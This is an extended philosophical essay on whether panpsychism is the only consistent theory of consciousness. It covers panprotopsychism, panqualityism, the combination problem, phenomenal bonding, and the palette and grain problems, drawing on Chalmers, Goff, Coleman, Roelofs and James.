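Panprotopsychism is usually defined as the view that matter has special properties that are not experiences but together make them up. Stoljar has pointed out that this definition is too loose, because an ordinary physicalist also thinks that experience consists of things that aren't experiences. Chalmers therefore adds two requirements. The special properties must be something other than the structure and behaviour that physicists describe, and someone who knew all about them and their arrangement, in another person's brain for example, must in principle be able to deduce what the resulting experience is like.

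Protophenomenal properties satisfy all of Nagel's premises, and panprotopsychists can also accept the five claims about experience that panpsychists want to hold jointly. Anyone who says that only panpsychism is consistent therefore needs a reason to exclude panprotopsychism.

One proposed reason is that the zombie argument works equally well against panprotopsychists, as Strawson and Goff thought Mary's case did. Chalmers thinks this extends the argument too far, because the zombie argument shows only that experience doesn't follow from structure and behaviour. We have less reason to think experience couldn't follow from something that is neither structure nor experience, because we have so little idea what such a thing would be.

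Our ignorance doesn't guarantee that panprotopsychism succeeds, because its defenders still have to explain how things that aren't subjects could add up to a subject (something that has experiences). Chalmers also describes a protophenomenal zombie, a being whose particles have all the special properties but which feels nothing. Such a being is somewhat harder to conceive clearly than an ordinary zombie because we know so little about the properties. Chalmers is inclined to think that panpsychists have the harder task, since they must explain how many subjects could combine into one, but he is far from certain.

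Levine's restated law shows another weakness. He thinks it is cheating to explain something by giving its parts a disposition to produce it. The laws for water molecules describe only how molecules behave towards one another, and liquidity follows from them. If panprotopsychists can say only that their special properties produce experience in brains, it is hard to tell their theory from a belief in basic laws. To avoid this, they must either describe the properties or explain why nobody can.

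### McGinn: a solution we can't understand

Colin McGinn argued in 1989 that some property of the brain explains consciousness in a natural way, but that human beings will never be able to form a concept of it. Owen Flanagan named this view mysterianism. McGinn doesn't call himself a panprotopsychist, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts his view as a version of panprotopsychism.

McGinn argues that we have only two ways to approach the property that connects experience to the brain, and that neither reaches it. We can attend to our own experiences, but this tells us nothing about how they depend on the brain. We can also study the brain with our senses and instruments, but then we find only things located in space, and we will infer only more things of that kind to explain them. McLaughlin compares our position, on this view, to that of a rabbit trying to understand quantum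 fields, though cleverer creatures might find the answer easy.

Mysterianism is consistent, and it meets Strawson's demand that emergence be intelligible to God, since God may understand what we can't. It is also nearly impossible to confirm. Every theory so far has failed, as we would expect if McGinn were right, but we would expect the same if the problem were merely difficult, or if experience had no basis of the kind he proposes. His argument is weakest where he assumes that scientists can infer only things like those they started from. Physicists started with falling stones and ended with quantum states, which are nothing like them.

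### Coleman: colours that nobody sees

Coleman has tried to say what the special properties are. His view is panqualityism. Closer To Truth's *Coleman's Panqualityism* (2026), a summary that Coleman has checked, describes the basis of the physical world as intrinsically qualitative but not intrinsically conscious. Herbert Feigl published the name in 1960 and credited it to Stephen Pepper. William James, Ernst Mach and Russell held versions of the view at different times.

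When you look at a ripe tomato, there is the redness, and there is your awareness of it. Panqualityists think a quality can exist without anyone being aware of it. On their view, basic matter has qualities of the same general kind as redness but no awareness of them, so there is nothing it is like to be an electron. Matter therefore contains no tiny subjects, and panqualityists needn't explain how such subjects combine.

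The other half of Coleman's theory in *Panpsychism and Neutral Monism* (2016) is David Rosenthal's version of the higher-order theory, on which a mental state is conscious when the person has a suitable thought about it. Coleman uses this to explain awareness by saying that qualities in the brain's sensory areas are not experienced until another brain system represents them. He therefore agrees with panpsychists that qualities cannot be reduced to what physicists describe, and with many physicalists that awareness is a function of part of the brain.

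Chalmers objects that panqualityism leaves out awareness. He asks us to imagine a being with all the qualities that your brain has, in the same arrangement, and with the same higher-order thoughts, but with no awareness of any of the qualities. Coleman calls such beings awareness zombies. If they are conceivable, the reasoning that panqualityists use against ordinary physicalists also defeats panqualityism. According to Coleman, Chalmers's case depends on awareness having a feel of its own, beyond the feel of the things we are aware of. If it did, that feel would be another quality that function alone could not supply.

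Coleman replies that awareness has no feel. When he attends to his awareness of red, he finds only the red. Viewers of a television programme don't see the camera, but they know there was one because there is a picture. Similarly, he thinks, we infer that we are aware from the fact that qualities are present to us.

Coleman supports the claim that awareness has no feel with a dilemma. If the feel of awareness had nothing in common with the red, it would be a puzzling extra sensation, and we couldn't recognise it as the feel of being aware *of red*. If the red somehow coloured it, we would experience red twice, once in the tomato and again in our awareness of the tomato, and Coleman is certain that he doesn't. He argues that if awareness has no feel, a zombie who lacks only awareness isn't conceivable, because in imagining a zombie we always subtract some felt quality, and here there would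 be none to subtract.

Levine finds the argument clever but unconvincing. He can easily conceive of a creature that has a quality without being aware of it, whether or not awareness has a feel. Coleman can hardly object to that, since his own theory requires electrons to be like this. He must instead be claiming that we can't conceive of a creature that has both the quality and the higher-order thoughts but still isn't aware of the quality. But someone who can imagine a brain working normally without experience can probably also imagine a brain thinking about a quality that isn't present to anyone. Coleman may be right that awareness has no feel, but awareness is still what distinguishes somebody seeing red from a red surface in the dark.

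Pain is also a problem for panqualityism. Pain that nobody feels is much harder to make sense of than redness that nobody sees, which people accept when they suppose that tomatoes stay red in a closed cupboard. Chalmers suggests that a panqualityist might allow some qualities that can't exist without awareness, but this would bring back the tiny subjects that Coleman wanted to avoid.

### What "only" can mean

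None of these difficulties amounts to a contradiction. McLaughlin rejects epiphenomenalism, emergence under basic laws and panpsychism, but says we can't rule out any of them by reasoning alone. This seems the right attitude to all the theories in the table.

Nagel's four premises therefore leave two options, panpsychism and panprotopsychism. Ruling out panprotopsychism requires Strawson's further premise that only experience can make up experience, which Coleman, for one, rejects. With that premise added, panpsychism is the only theory left in the table, so "the only consistent theory" means the only theory consistent with all five premises.

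That is still worth knowing for someone who finds them all hard to deny. But the same person will want panpsychism to avoid the other theories' problems, and it isn't clear that it does. In *How Exactly does Panpsychism Help Explain Consciousness?*, Goff acknowledges arguments that each form of panpsychism shares a problem with one of its rivals. Constitutive panpsychism seems to face a gap like physicalism's, and emergent panpsychism seems to face dualism's problem with extra laws and causes.

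## Whether many conscious subjects can make up one

Constitutive panpsychism seems to face an explanatory gap like physicalism's. If the particles in your brain have experiences and you have a much richer one, constitutive panpsychists must explain how the particles' experiences make up yours, with nothing added. The philosopher William Seager named this the combination problem in 1995.

Suppose someone knew what it is like to be each particle in your brain, and also knew all the physical facts about how the particles are arranged and affect one another. If constitutive panpsychism is true, that person could in principle work out what it is like to be you, without needing a further law of nature that links such arrangements to a person's experience. On this view, it would also be impossible for a universe to have the same physics and the same experiences in its particles while you felt nothing.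 In *The Combination Problem for Panpsychism*, Chalmers stresses that panpsychists may use physics as well as the particles' experiences to explain ours, though he thinks this still looks very hard.

Constitutive panpsychists can't easily relax this standard, because they hold physicalists to it and their account of how pain can move your hand depends on it. Emergent panpsychists don't claim that small subjects make up large ones, so it is much less obvious that the problem threatens them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Possible Solutions to the Subject-Summing Problem* explains.

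Coleman (2014), in *The Real Combination Problem*, gives a deliberately simple account of how the qualities of particles could make up a person's experience. You feel cold and tired, and you smell roast beef. Some particles in your brain have the quality of coldness, others have tiredness and others have the smell, and your experience is all of these together, much as a painting is its patches of paint. Once the right patches are in the right places, the painting must exist. But most panpsychists think that a felt quality is always like something *for* whatever has it. On this view, a particle with a feeling of cold is a subject, so panpsychists have to explain how many such subjects make up the one who has your experience, as well as how the qualities combine.

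### James's hundred feelings

William James described the difficulty in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), where he attacked the theory that minds consist of "mind dust", or tiny mental atoms. He imagined a hundred feelings shuffled and packed as close together as possible. Each would remain the feeling it always was, "shut in its own skin, windowless", and ignorant of the others. If a consciousness belonging to the whole group appeared, he argued, it would be a hundred-and-first feeling and a totally new fact. Some curious physical law might create it whenever the hundred came together, but nobody could deduce it from them.

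James's other example is a sentence of twelve words. If twelve men are each told one of the words and think of it as hard as they can, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence, whether the men stand in a row or are jammed together. People do talk about public opinion and the spirit of the age, but James took this to be a figure of speech and didn't believe there was a further mind beyond those of the individuals.

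James's reason for saying this was more sweeping than the passage suggests. He thought that *nothing* combines. He held that water is just the old atoms in a new position, and that its supposedly new properties are the atoms' joint effects on our senses and on other things. If that were the whole objection, it would apply to chemistry as much as to panpsychism. Chalmers thinks the view is defensible, but too many philosophers reject it for it to carry much weight against panpsychism.

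Coleman's earlier paper *Mental Chemistry* (2012) argues that James went wrong by treating every whole as a heap, like a pile of bricks in which each brick stays as it was. In other wholes, the parts change when they combine. When hydrogen and oxygen form water, they share electrons, so each atom changes, and the molecule acquires an electrical polarity that none of the atoms had. In a lasagne, the wine gets into the tomatoes and the onions turn garlicky, and the dish has a taste of its own that still follows from its ingredients.

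So if minds are a special case, it must be because they are minds. An example by the American philosopher Ned Block, which Stoljar turned against panpsychists, suggests that they are. Tiny aliens build spaceships the size of electrons and protons, and fly them so that they behave just like those particles. Human settlers arrive, breathe the air and eat the crops, and after some years their bodies consist entirely of alien ships. The settlers are now full of conscious beings, but this doesn't make it any easier to see why the settlers themselves are conscious. (A panpsychist could object that they consist of ships and not of aliens. Coleman points out that we can drop the ships and let the aliens do the flying themselves.)

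### The subject-summing argument

Goff turned this worry into an argument, and Chalmers has given a similar one. In outline it runs:

1. Take any group of subjects, with any experiences. We can coherently conceive of those subjects existing, with those experiences, and no other subject existing.
2. Whatever we can conceive of in this way is possible, provided that we fully understand what we are conceiving of.
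3. We do fully understand it, because having an experience shows us what it is for something to feel that way.
4. So any group of subjects could exist, with their experiences, without any further subject.
5. If constitutive panpsychism is true, the subjects in your brain could not exist, with their experiences, unless you existed too.

It follows that constitutive panpsychism is false. To illustrate, Goff imagined seven subjects who each see one colour of the spectrum. We can suppose without contradiction that they exist and that nobody sees white.

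Goff used to say that we can't conceive of seven Lego bricks piled on top of one another without a tower. In *The Phenomenal Bonding Solution to the Combination Problem*, he takes this back, because James's view that there are no wholes may be wrong but doesn't contradict itself. He now thinks Lego differs from experience in how well we understand what we are imagining. Our concept of Lego doesn't tell us what Lego is, since that depends on the chemistry of the plastic, so what we can imagine about Lego is a poor guide to what is possible. He thinks our concept of experience does tell us what experience is.

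Goff defends the second premise by imagining an all-powerful and perfectly rational being that tries to create an object with a million sides. The being examines the idea thoroughly and finds nothing wrong with it, but fails because such an object just happens to be impossible. If that could happen, Goff says, he would start to lose his grip on what "possible" means.

Goff's explanation of the Lego case is odd, because learning the chemistry of plastic wouldn't bring anyone closer to seeing that there must be a tower. He also counts shape among the things we fully understand. So if we replace the bricks with plain geometrical cubes, his reasoning seems to show that cubes could stand on one another without making up a stack. Subjects would then no longer be a special case. A better explanation may be that nothing we care about would be missing if there were cubes but no stack, whereas it matters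 a great deal whether there is somebody who feels something as well as the particles.

As it stands, the argument leaves out physics, which panpsychists can also use. The panpsychist zombie argument includes it. This zombie is an exact copy of a person, with every particle in the same place, obeying the same laws and having the same microexperience, but there is nothing it is like to be the copy. The zombie in the argument against physicalism contains no experience at all, whereas this one's particles have experiences. If such a being is possible, physics and microexperience together don't guarantee an experience like ours.

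This is a bigger problem for panpsychists than for most other people. The usual reason for rejecting physicalism is that we can conceive of a physical duplicate without experience. If panpsychists say that their own zombies are conceivable but impossible, physicalists can say the same about the ordinary kind. Panpsychists also can't easily deny that we know what an experience is by having it, since Goff argues that the case against physicalism depends on that too. Many physicalists already reject both assumptions, so the problem doesn't threaten their view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the argument from the unknown inner nature of matter isn't affected, but panpsychists who had only that argument left could account for consciousness in electrons and not in people.

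### Can one point of view contain another?

The objection so far is that small subjects don't guarantee a large one. Coleman's stronger objection is that small subjects *can't* make up a large one, whatever else is true of them. Shani and Williams (2025), in *The incoherence challenge for subject combination*, find both objections in the literature and distinguish them by strength. The distinction matters because learning more might fill a gap in our understanding but won't remove a contradiction. If Coleman is right, constitutive panpsychism contradicts itself, and the search for the only consistent theory has gone badly wrong.

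Coleman argues that things that combine must still exist afterwards. The atoms in a water molecule change when they join, but they are still there, and if you take one away you no longer have water. So if two subjects combine, both must survive as subjects, each with its own point of view. Suppose one sees only red and the other only blue. If a single point of view remains after they combine, at least one of the original subjects no longer exists, which Coleman calls "a fight to the death". The subjects can't each contribute part of a point of view either, because a point of view exists wholly or not at all. If you gave a friend your taste of chocolate by telepathy, he would gain an experience but none of your perspective. And if both original subjects survive, any third subject is something they have produced, as parents produce a child, and doesn't consist of them.

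The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the contradiction. What it is like to be you at this moment depends on your having the experiences you have and no others. The same is true of a stranger. If your mind and the stranger's made up one larger mind, it would have to have only your experiences and also only the stranger's.

This is a contradiction only if the larger mind must take on both points of view as its own. A part can have a feature that the whole lacks. The oxygen atom in a water molecule has exactly eight protons and each hydrogen atom has exactly one, while the molecule has ten. These facts are consistent because each limit applies only to the atom. In the same way, a subject could go on seeing only red while belonging to a larger subject that sees red and blue.

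Coleman could answer that the small subject's point of view then contributes nothing to the large one, which merely happens to include the same colour. That is a fair complaint, but it repeats the earlier one, that the large subject doesn't follow from the small ones. To get a contradiction, he needs to show that two subjects can't share an experience. Yet in *Mental Chemistry* he allows that two minds might somehow share an experience and still be two, as long as what one could introspect might differ from what the other could. A small subject with one experience and a large subject with that one and many more would seem to meet this condition.

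It remains very hard to picture a mind with minds inside it. PhilPapers' *The combination problem for panpsychism* notes that some versions of the combination problem start from the whole rather than the parts, because many features of our mental lives seem impossible to break down. Goff's objection to Strawson, that we notice no tiny experiences within our own, is of this kind. Chalmers suggests that introspection might reveal the nature of pain without revealing what a particular pain consists of, just as you can know what a party is without knowing who is at this one. The suggestion is reasonable, but a physicalist will ask why a pain couldn't then consist of neurons.

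### Pleading ignorance

The simplest reply to the subject-summing argument is that we don't know what microexperience is like, so the fact that it seems able to occur without ours is weak evidence that it can. Chalmers imagines a better-informed Mary, who learns in her black and white room all of physics and also what it is like to be a quark or a photon, and asks whether she could then work out what it is like to see red. He thinks the case is inconclusive, because anyone who grasped such experiences might see how they are connected with ours. Luke Roelofs argues in the blog post *Composite Subjectivity and the Panpsychic Universe* that we can hardly avoid getting microexperience wrong, because it would be extremely simple, inert and unreflective, and we imagine it with minds that reflect and pay attention.

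This objection somewhat weakens Goff's argument. His third premise is plausible for pain because we have felt pain, but no human being has felt what an electron feels, so the step from "conceivable" to "possible" is least secure for the subjects panpsychists care about. But the first premise seemed true before anyone said what the subjects were experiencing. Whether they have toothaches, see colours or feel something nobody has ever felt, it still seems conceivable that they exist without a further subject. Learning more about each particle's experience seems a bit like learning more about what each of James's twelve men has in mind. It is hard to see how this would help the panpsychist unless the missing facts are of some quite unexpected kind.

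Another reply is that everybody has a combination problem. *Panpsychism's combination problem is a problem for everyone* (Mendelovici 2019) starts from the fact that you have many experiences at once. You may be hearing traffic, looking out of a window and thinking about lunch, and these experiences are united in a way that yours and your neighbour's are not. According to one well-known account, this means that you have a further experience that includes them all. According to another, by Barry Dainton, it means that they are joined by a relation that you also experience. On either account there is a new experience besides the ones that are united, and nobody has fully explained how that happens.

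Mendelovici's other cases concern how mental states fit together. Different areas of the brain deal with colour and with shape, but you see one red square. Similarly, thinking that Lisa loves Sally is more than thinking of Lisa, of loving and of Sally. Since problems like these arise for any theory, Mendelovici proposes that we are ignorant of certain key facts about how mental things combine, and may never learn them. If she is right, our failure to see how particles' experiences could make up ours is no evidence that they don't.

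The comparison works better for experiences than for subjects. The redness and the squareness both belong to you from the start, and the question is how they come together in one mind, whereas panpsychists begin with a great many minds. Mendelovici treats the new experience and the new subject as separate problems and points out that a theory could face one without the other. When two subjects combined, for instance, both might come to have the joint experience, without a third subject. She finds this excessive, because every particle involved in your experience would presumably then have the whole of it. She also cites Roelofs's argument that physicalists have a problem of mental combination too, if they think a conscious thing could owe its consciousness entirely to conscious parts. But physicalists can deny that neurons are conscious, while panpsychists must accept that particles are.

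If nobody understands mental combination, the combination problem isn't a special reason to reject panpsychism. But physicalists also say that we don't know how experience arises from the brain, and panpsychism was supposed to improve on that.

### Phenomenal bonding

Goff accepts the subject-summing argument as far as step 4. Subjects don't add up to a further subject merely by existing, just as engine parts don't add up to an engine unless they stand in the right relations to one another. But there may be a relation, which he calls phenomenal bonding, that guarantees a further subject whenever subjects stand in it.

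A panpsychist zombie has all the relations that physicists describe, so bonding can't simply be another relation they describe. Goff replies that physicists describe only the mathematical structure of relations such as distance, and that bonding might be what one of those relations is in itself. If so, we may leave out the bonding when we imagine the zombie, just as Russellian monists think we leave out the particles' inner natures when we imagine an ordinary zombie.

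Nobody can say what bonding is like, and Goff explains why we shouldn't expect to. You can introspect only one subject, yourself, and you can't observe anyone else's experience. So you never observe two subjects, as subjects, standing in any relation. We can think of bonding only as whatever relation produces further subjects. Goff admits that this is a kind of mysterianism, but he accepts it because he thinks panpsychism is very probably true on other grounds.

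The explanation is ingenious, but it would account for our having no idea of bonding equally well if bonding didn't exist. It also weakens his case against panprotopsychists. If some feature of matter that we can't conceive of turns many subjects into one, it is harder to insist that no such feature could produce a subject from things that aren't subjects. Siddharth's *Against Phenomenal Bonding* (2021) criticises both Goff's proposal and a similar one by Gregory Miller. One reason to doubt bonding is that subjects seem by nature unified and private, so that no relation could join them. Defenders of bonding can fairly ask for an argument that subjects must be like that.

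Chalmers considers a more definite candidate, co-consciousness, the relation between two experiences that one subject has together, such as the sight and the sound of a drum. If one particle's experience were co-conscious with another's, there might have to be a new subject who had both. Whether this produces human minds depends on how widely the relation holds, and he finds problems whether it is common or rare.

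If A is co-conscious with B, and B with C, then A seems to be co-conscious with C as well. Suppose the bonding relation, which combines many subjects into one, works the same way. The particles in your head stand in spatial and causal relations to those in your chair, which stand in such relations to those in the floor, and so on without end. If any of these relations is the bonding relation, it joins everything into a single subject the size of the universe, and you are not a separate subject.

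Suppose instead that bonds don't pass along chains, and that each one creates a subject out of just two particles. If each of 100 particles bonds with every other, there are 4,950 new subjects (100 × 99 ÷ 2), and none of them has the experiences of all 100 particles. The new subjects could bond with one another, but each round can at most double the number of particles in a subject. Even for 100 particles, vastly fewer than a brain has, it would take seven rounds to form a subject that includes them all, and the second round alone would add more than twelve million subjects.

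Panpsychists need a relation that holds throughout the relevant part of a brain and doesn't extend beyond it. Chalmers identifies relations that roughly fit, such as the way a brain integrates information. But that relation isn't fundamental, because it holds because of a huge number of smaller interactions. If those interactions somehow add up to bonding, panpsychists have a new combination problem about relations.

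Goff's drastic solution is to take it as the default that subjects always combine, at least for constitutive panpsychists who can't tell by observation which subjects combine. He thinks the two simplest hypotheses are that subjects always combine and that they never do, and if they never did, there would be no people. On this view, every group of particles, however scattered, makes up a subject, which is close to what he concluded from his argument about Lot's wife. The bonding relation could be the spatial relation, which holds between all material things.

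Letting every group of particles form a subject works better than letting only pairs do so. With 100 particles there are about 1.3 × 10^30 groups of two or more, including the group of all 100. So there will be a subject made up of exactly the particles in your brain that matter. But there will also be one for the same particles minus any one of them, and another for every further subtraction, and it is hard to say which of these is you. Readers who accept borderline cases of consciousness, which Goff rejects, have less reason to follow him.

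Even if bonding exists, it may not save constitutive panpsychism, for which Goff says in a note that he takes the combination problem to be *insoluble*. He thinks that bonded particles could intelligibly produce a larger subject, which is a weaker claim than that they could constitute one. If God wills that there be light, we can see why there must be light, but the light doesn't consist of God's willing it. If your experience is related to the particles' experiences in the same way, it is something over and above them, and it doesn't automatically inherit their effects on your body. Chalmers is more hopeful about constitutive panpsychism. He counts bonding among the more promising approaches and isn't sure that there is a decisive objection to every version of it.

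### Shared experiences

Roelofs has worked out one of the most detailed versions of constitutive panpsychism, in which particles combine without creating new experiences. When your hand touches a table, you touch it too, but there is only one touching. Perhaps a whole has its parts' experiences in much the same way, so that one experience belongs to both the part and the whole. Chalmers describes two forms of this proposal. In the basic form, every composite thing inherits its parts' experiences, so a bus has the toothaches of all its passengers. In the conditional form, a whole inherits them only when its parts meet some further condition, such as standing in the right relations to one another.

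If experiences can belong to more than one subject, both of Coleman's original subjects survive. The large subject is also related to the small ones, because it shares their experiences. This is an advance on James, who assumed that subjects cannot share feelings.

Chalmers objects to the claim that a whole inherits the experiences of its parts, because we can easily conceive of all the small subjects having their experiences while the whole has none. For example, a passenger's toothache gives us no reason to think that the bus is in pain. Roelofs could reply that the inheritance is necessary even though no amount of reasoning would reveal it. But physicalists posit the same kind of link between pain and the brain, and Chalmers does not accept it in either case.

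James's twelve men raise a different difficulty. If the row of men inherits what each man thinks, it has all twelve words, but it might have them as twelve separate thoughts, in which case nobody is thinking the sentence. So a defender of inheritance also needs to explain what unites experiences within a subject. Mendelovici's point applies fully here, because nobody else has a finished account of that.

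Roelofs, who has read and written a great deal about the combination problem, admits to never being quite sure what counts as "solving" it. Sharing is a good candidate if a solution only has to explain coherently how large and small subjects are related. But if a solution has to make panpsychist zombies inconceivable, no one has come close. Panpsychists who settle for the easier standard will have to let physicalists use it too.

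### Streams without subjects

Anyone who thinks that small subjects make up large ones has to deny that large subjects are fundamental. Chalmers suggests that the subject-summing argument may get much of its force from a hidden assumption that they are. If we picture a subject as indivisible, like a pearl, then it seems obvious that a hundred subjects can't make up another one.

A thought experiment gives an independent reason to doubt this picture. If surgeons transplanted each half of your brain into a different body, and two people woke up who both remembered being you, it would be hard to say which of them you were. Some philosophers conclude that there needn't be an answer, just as there needn't be one about which of two clubs is the original after a split. If subjects are like clubs, it is less surprising that they should be made up of other things. But we understand completely how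 members make up a club, because we know which meetings, rules and subscriptions are involved. Comparing subjects to clubs doesn't explain what particles have to do to make up a subject.

A more radical option is to say that there are experiences but no subjects who have them. Ernst Mach, Russell and the later James were at least tempted by this view. Since philosophers define an experience as what it is like *for* something, many will find it hard to understand what an experience without a subject could be. Denying subjects also doesn't remove the problem, because experiences still come in separate streams. Your toothache goes together with your view of the dentist's lamp, but not with the dentist's view of your teeth. If each particle has its own stream, Chalmers asks how a large number of them could add up to a single new one, and he doesn't find this obviously easier than the original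 question. We can restate James's argument with a hundred streams, and we would still have to explain where the hundred-and-first comes from.

Treating subjects as streams of experience does help, because there is no obvious reason why a stream, unlike a point of view, should be all or nothing, and two streams might perhaps overlap. Those who take this view could go further and deny that there are real facts about which experiences go together. But then you would have no unified experience to explain, and most panpsychists attributed experience to particles in order to explain experiences like yours.

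## How a few simple experiences could yield the colours and shapes we experience

Even if panpsychists could explain how the particles in your brain make up a single subject, you, they would still have to explain why you see a red square or taste mint when each particle has only some extremely simple experience. Chalmers treats this as two further problems, one about the qualities of experience and one about its structure. Both are hardest for Russellian panpsychists because they believe that experiences are the inner nature of properties such as mass and charge, which ties the experiences of particles closely to what physicists have discovered about them.

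### The palette problem

Physicists describe fundamental particles by a handful of properties, such as mass, charge and spin. If each property has one quality of experience as its inner nature, there are only a handful of basic qualities. Coleman points out that giving each type of particle its own quality wouldn't add many, and physicists' standard list has only seventeen types.

The palette problem, as Chalmers calls it, is the puzzle of how a few basic qualities could yield the enormous variety of human experience. Lee, Vazirian and colleagues (2024) report in *A psychophysical analysis of the discernible palette for colour names* that an early estimate put the number of colours people can tell apart at about 10 million. A later calculation gave 2.28 million, and other researchers concluded that there are at least 1.7 million. In their own experiment, Lee, Vazirian and colleagues asked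 31 people to choose examples of nine colour names on a screen. From the range of choices, they estimated that people can distinguish nearly 100,000 pinks and more than 160,000 greens. None of these figures includes smells, sounds or pains.

The estimates may exaggerate the variety of our experience. Papineau (2015), in *Can We Really See a Million Colours?*, notes that they come from showing people two samples side by side. When people see the samples one after the other, most can reliably tell apart only a few dozen. Papineau suggests that we may have only a hundred or so different experiences of single colours, plus an ability to see that two neighbouring surfaces differ. But even a hundred colour experiences would far outnumber the basic physical properties.

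A few ingredients can combine in a great many ways. A screen produces only three kinds of light, but with 256 levels of each it can display about 16.8 million combinations. It is harder to explain how experiences as different as a pain and a colour could have the same ingredients. In *Phenomenal Blending and the Palette Problem*, Roelofs (2014) quotes the philosopher Michael Lockwood, who observed that neurons involved in hearing are much like those involved in seeing, although a sound is nothing like a flash. Lockwood compared making such different experiences from such similar ingredients to painting a Turner sunset with only black and white paint.

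### Blending a few qualities

One answer is that a few basic qualities blend to produce all the others. Roelofs uses "blending" to mean that someone who has two qualities of experience in the right relation automatically has another one. The ingredients remain, and experiencing the result is just experiencing them together. Chalmers finds it plausible that if you are aware of some redness and some whiteness in the same place, you are aware of pinkness there. Even pink may be more complicated, since the pinks people chose in a study by Lee and colleagues included much bluer hues than the reds did. At least some pinks would probably need another ingredient.

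Blending seems to need a single subject who is aware of both qualities. If you see only red and your neighbour sees only white, nobody sees pink. One person seeing both isn't enough either, because a red spot beside a white spot isn't pink. Panpsychists therefore can't use blending until they have explained how the separate experiences of particles come to belong to one subject. Even then, Chalmers notes, if the particles' experiences were merely joined, the larger subject might have only the few qualities that the particles had.

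William James denied that tastes blend. When his students said that the taste of lemonade contains the tastes of lemon and sugar, he answered that both are completely absent from it. Roelofs thinks this confuses two claims. Someone drinking lemonade doesn't taste only sourness, but sourness may still be part of what they taste. Similarly, a litre of water fills a small cup in the sense that there is enough of it, though not in the sense that it fits exactly.

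A quality can seem simple when it isn't, so red could have ingredients even though it doesn't seem to. A guitar chord can sound like one simple thing to an untrained listener, but people who learn the individual notes begin to hear them in it. Pain also seems simple, yet in rare cases people feel the sensation without finding it unpleasant.

The basic qualities can't be ones we already know, because no combination of colours could make a headache. Roelofs suggests that we experience the basic qualities all the time, but only in combination, so we can't imagine any of them separately. Similarly, someone terrified of spiders may be unable to imagine how a friend finds a tarantula adorable. They can picture the spider, and they know what it is to find something adorable, but they can't picture the spider without the fear.

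Goff objects that if the taste of mint and the sight of red came from the same few ingredients, they would have something in common, and they don't. Coleman replies that all qualities may lie on a continuum, as colours do, so that one could in principle get from red to mint by tiny steps. He says that on the edge of sleep it can already be hard to tell whether you heard or felt a thump. Where two senses seem completely unrelated, we may lack a sense that would connect them, such as a shark's electrical sense. Roelofs (2020), in *Consciousness, Revelation, and Confusion*, calls the continuum claim "at least dubitable", though not obviously false.

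The main problem with this approach is that nobody can identify a single basic quality or say how the basic qualities produce red. Roelofs admits that, for now, the hypothesis is mostly a claim that an explanation exists rather than an explanation itself. Chalmers also thinks we can conceive of the basic qualities and all the physical processes in a brain existing without any blending. If so, the appeal to blending leaves the same kind of gap that panpsychists find in physicalism.

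### Starting with all the qualities

Another answer is that every basic quality we experience, from redness to mintiness, is already present in the smallest things. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Patrick Lewtas has defended a view of this kind. It doesn't have to explain how redness and mintiness could come from the same ingredients, but it requires a much longer list of fundamental properties.

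The more serious problem is that, with only a few physical properties and a huge number of qualities, most qualities would have no physical role and therefore no effects. Chalmers points out that this is epiphenomenalism again.

To avoid this, panpsychists could say that one physical property has different inner natures in different places. Charge might be a kind of redness in one electron and a kind of mintiness in another. But, as Chalmers says, the apparent simplicity of physics would then conceal a vast number of basic properties and laws that all happened to produce the same behaviour. It would also be hard to explain why the right electrons are in the right place, such as minty ones when we eat a mint, since nothing physical distinguishes them from the red ones.

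### Why experience seems smooth

When you look at a plain red wall, the red seems perfectly smooth. But if constitutive panpsychism is true, your experience of it consists of an enormous number of microexperiences. The philosopher Grover Maxwell asked how a smooth expanse of red could involve separate events among huge numbers of electrons and ions, which is known as the grain problem. In *Mental Chemistry*, Coleman writes that the parts we do find in our consciousness are distinct more like waves in the sea than like the dots in a Seurat painting.

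Panpsychists can't easily dismiss introspection as a poor guide, because they rely on it against physicalism. Chalmers sets out the difficulty as the revelation argument:

1. Introspection reveals the nature of consciousness.
2. If constitutive panpsychism is true, our consciousness consists of a vast number of microexperiences.
3. Whatever consciousness consists of is part of its nature.
4. Introspection doesn't reveal a vast number of microexperiences.

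It follows that constitutive panpsychism is false. Chalmers thinks the best reply is to reject the claim that what consciousness consists of is part of its nature. You can know what pain is without knowing what a particular pain consists of, just as you can know what a party is without knowing who the guests are at a particular one.

Some physicalists say that a pain could then consist of neurons firing. Roelofs answers that we can work out how two properties are related only if we know the nature of both. Someone who understood squares but not triangles couldn't work out that every square divides into four right-angled triangles. We know what pain is from having it, and we know the properties that physicists describe, yet we still can't see how those properties could make up pain. Roelofs thinks we can therefore conclude that they don't. But we don't know what microexperiences are like,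 so our failure to see how they could make up a pain isn't evidence that they couldn't.

This gives panpsychists a principled reason to treat the two cases differently. Panprotopsychists can use it equally well, because we know just as little about the special properties they believe in. It also doesn't explain why experience seems smooth. If the microexperiences are part of your experience, you might expect to notice at least a few of them.

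Roelofs argues that we don't notice individual microexperiences because noticing an experience requires attending to it separately, which a brain can't do with microexperiences. What happens in the rest of the brain may depend on whether a neuron fires but, as far as anyone knows, not on what each of its ions did. The microexperiences therefore run together, like the sounds of countless bits of water in the roar of the sea, an example Leibniz also used. Because we don't notice any parts, we wrongly conclude that there are none. The philosopher David Armstrong called a similar error the headless woman illusion, in which people who can't see a woman's head get the vivid impression that she doesn't have one.

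This is a plausible account of how experience could have unnoticed parts. But Armstrong used the illusion to defend materialism. He thought we fail to notice that our experiences are physical and wrongly conclude that they aren't. Panpsychists who borrow the idea need Roelofs's point about knowing both natures to stop physicalists from using it the same way.

### Four claims that seem to contradict one another

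Experience has a structure as well as qualities. Your visual field has a left and a right, and colours vary in hue, brightness and saturation. By structure, Chalmers means both how the parts of something fit together and the ways in which it can vary. Two things have the same structure if we can match their parts so that the relations between them match as well, as the notes on a page match the notes of a performance. Chalmers's structural mismatch argument starts from four claims:

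1. Microexperience has the same structure as the physical world at the smallest scale.
2. The structure of microexperience makes up the structure of our experience.
3. Physical structure at the smallest scale makes up physical structure at larger scales, such as that of the brain.
4. The structure of our experience differs from the large-scale physical structure of the brain.

Russellian panpsychists seem committed to microexperience having the same structure as microphysics, because an experience that plays the role of mass should vary as mass does. Constitutive panpsychists seem committed to microexperience making up our experience, and hardly anyone denies that small-scale physical structure makes up large-scale physical structure. If two sets of parts have the same structure, the wholes they make up should too. Together, these claims imply that our experience has the same structure as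 the brain, but it seems obvious that it doesn't.

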